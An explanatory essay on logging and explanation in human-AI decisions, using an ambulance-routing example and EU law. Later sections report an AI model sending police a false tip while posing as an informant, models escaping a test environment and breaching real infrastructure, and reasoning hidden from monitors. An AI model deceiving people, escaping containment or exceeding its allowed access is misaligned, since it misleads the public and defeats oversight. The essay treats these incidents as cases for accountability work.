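Two dispatchers might each approve the AI's route over the east bridge four seconds after it appears. One has just heard from the police that officers are waving ambulances across. The other has approved every route that week without reading it. Both leave the same log entry, "proposed 21:05:10, approved 21:05:14", so a reviewer who has only that entry cannot tell whether the dispatcher used judgement in approving the route.

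The missing reasons also affect who should answer for the outcome. In the table, the crew meets the same barrier each time.

| What a full record shows | Where the main failure probably lies |
|---|---|
| **The screen did not show how old the bridge record was** | The designer of the screen |
| **The vendor knew that the road feed stalls every evening and did not tell the ambulance service** | The vendor |
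| **The dispatcher had three other callers and a few seconds to decide** | The employer, which set the staffing |
| **The dispatcher knew of the closure, saw the old record and gave no reason for approving** | The dispatcher |
| **The dispatcher noted that police were letting ambulances across, but they had just stopped** | Perhaps nobody, since the decision was reasonable at the time |

A log that contains only the proposal and the approval makes the dispatcher look responsible in all five cases, because the dispatcher's click is the last entry. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Recording people's reasons can therefore protect them from unfair blame as well as expose their mistakes.

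Could a reviewer detect routine approval from behaviour alone? Sometimes, if the control room later finds out which proposals were wrong. Suppose a dispatcher approved all 1,000 proposals in a month. If errors are independent, the chance that an attentive dispatcher would have missed every wrong one is:

chance of missing every error = (1 − correct rejection rate)^(number of errors)

If the AI makes ten errors in a month, a dispatcher who normally catches half of them would miss all ten only about once in a thousand months, so a record of approving everything is strong evidence that nobody was checking. If the AI makes two errors, the same dispatcher would miss both one month in four, so the same record is very weak evidence. As the AI becomes more reliable, a reviewer can learn less from approvals alone, and the recorded reasons matter more.

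Requiring a reason for every click would fail, as it did in the Saudi hospitals where staff typed "Gjgfh" as the reason. The control room could ask only when a decision is unusual, for example when a dispatcher approves a route that depends on an old record or overrides one that looks sound. The software can store much of the rest automatically, including what was on the screen, what the dispatcher opened and how many calls were waiting. A recorded phone call from the police may explain an override better than a reason picked from a menu.

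### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act classifies systems that dispatch emergency services as high-risk, so the Act's main duties would very probably apply to the ambulance router. Four of its articles match the audiences fairly closely.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems perform after sale. Other articles require the provider and the deployer (the Act's name for the organisation that uses a system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 specifies the contents of logs in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result, but they need not record why those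 people agreed.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the employer instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. For the router, the instructions should state that closures arrive 15 minutes late.

Article 14, on oversight, requires the system's design to let the people supervising it understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. Awareness is a modest requirement, because people in experiments often accepted wrong advice even after learning that the aid could fail. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors supervisors catch.

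Article 86 gives people the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This suits joint decisions, because a deployer cannot describe the AI's role properly without also describing what the human team member did. If the ambulance service never recorded why the dispatcher approved the bridge, it will have to reconstruct the reason from memory.

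In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products that EU safety law regulates, such as lifts. Article 86 is in a separate chapter but depends on the same list of high-risk uses, which leaves some doubt about how far people can rely on it before December 2027.

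### What counts as an explanation

EU data protection law already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. An Austrian court had found that the agency failed to give her meaningful information about how it reached that rating.

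The Court of Justice held that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. In the ambulance case, for example, the family could be told that the router would have ranked the motorway first if its record had listed the bridge as closed. They could check this against the time of the police call.

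The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each one. An earlier ruling, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA makes that harder. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company deciding on the contract "draws strongly" on it. The legal effect of an employee's approval may therefore depend on how much judgement the employee used, which is hard to establish without a record of their reasons.

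### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was the police department's page for unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

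Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and rates the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. In this case the tip was marked as spam, which limited the harm. A more convincing tip might have taken detectives' time or reached a victim's family.

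Both sides held some record of the event, so more storage alone would not have shortened the delay. Anthropic's investigation of the earlier security incidents shows how many records there can be to search. After finding the fourth case, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person working full time and reading one a minute would need more than 75 years to review them.

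The model's reasons would have helped only after someone had found the tip, because nobody reads the reasons for an action they don't know about. A label identifying the sender as an AI might have helped the police, but it would have gone unread in a spam folder. At level 1 for the public, the draft of IEEE 7001 similarly requires a system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the model instead posed as someone with knowledge of the murder.

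The most useful record would probably have been a short, separate list of everything the model sent to outside organisations, with police, health and government sites at the top and a named person responsible for reading it. The tip went out on a Saturday. If that person had checked the list every working day, they could have found the tip on Monday, and the list could have included the police department's contact details. Whoever allowed the model to submit forms on live websites should also have recorded why, because in a process without approvals, people exercise their judgement when they grant that permission.

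American law would have done little to speed up the report. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, but these laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Their scope is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Law & AI finds it far from clear that even this breach triggered the state reporting laws, so a tip in a spam folder would be less likely to trigger them. OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, according to the institute's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

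### Objections to opening the record

A person can understand a refusal without receiving the algorithm, so the ruling in C-203/22 answers much of companies' objection that explanations give away trade secrets. If a company says that even the explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22* describes this as a closed procedure. The procedure protects the secret, but a customer refused a ten-euro contract may have to sue to find out why.

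Security can be a good reason to withhold details. Anthropic did not name the organisations whose websites its models had misused, partly because naming them could have exposed weaknesses in their systems and partly because they asked not to be named. It did notify each government agency involved and brief the White House. A team can reasonably publish less than it tells the affected organisation, as long as it tells that organisation promptly.

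Privacy is harder to reconcile with a good log. The hospital vacuum cleaner in the IEEE draft can leave all personal data out of its log, but an ambulance log without the patient's address or the dispatcher's actions would be useless to an investigator. Recordings of dispatchers' voices also contain signs of their mood, which EU law generally forbids employers to analyse. The usual answer is to give each audience only the part of the record it needs. The family would get an explanation of their call, the auditor would get figures without names, and the investigator would get the full record under seal. The employer would get patterns across the service, and individual records only for a specific reason.

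Deleting logs early also protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence. Anthropic found the January security incident at least six months after it happened. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not cover such tests, but a developer that kept transcripts for only six months could have lost the record of this incident before anyone knew to look for it. A control room could keep records of routine calls briefly and keep them longer for any call with a late arrival, a complaint or an override.

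People may also game a system once they know how it works. Whether that matters depends on what they change. A customer who learns that late payments lowered her score and starts paying on time has become a better risk. If she learns instead that a certain type of postal address raises the score, she can improve it without becoming a better risk, which is a reason to fix the score. Gaming inside the team is a bigger problem, because a dispatcher who knows that reviewers look for reasons can type "checked with police" every time, whether or not it is true. Reviewers can compare a sample of such entries with the phone log, which is one more reason to record events as well as reasons.

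Organisations may also write explanations to defend themselves. An ambulance service facing a lawsuit has a strong incentive to describe the dispatcher's approval as careful judgement, and a language model could draft a persuasive account in seconds. The group that drafted IEEE 7001 debated a version of this problem. Interpretation makes a raw log easier to understand, but an interpretation generated by the system itself can introduce errors or bias. Keeping both helps, provided the log is time-stamped and nobody can edit it after the event, because an investigator can then check the explanation against the log. Aviation adds another safeguard by separating safety investigations from the assignment of blame, which gives crews less reason to shape their accounts.

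A record of an AI's reasons is of little use if nobody can read it. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI whose reasoning people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder to scrutinise. In the security incidents at Anthropic, for example, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to real systems. To judge how serious Claude's behaviour was, an investigator needs to know whether it had recognised that the systems were real. The commands it sent could look the same either way, so its written reasoning may be the best available evidence.

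That evidence is becoming scarcer as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Written reasoning is still useful, even though it can leave out what decided an answer. Korbak and colleagues therefore ask developers to consider how their design choices affect whether others can monitor a model's reasoning.

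Investigators can also rerun the case with one fact changed, which doesn't require readable reasoning but does require a log of the exact input, the settings and the model version. They could rerun the ambulance call with the bridge marked as closed and check whether the motorway moved to the top. This would answer the family's main question and perhaps meet the Court's standard for an explanation. A rerun is less useful for finding out whether an agent that broke into a company's server had recognised that the server was real. It shows how the agent responds to a changed situation, but two agents can respond alike for different reasons.
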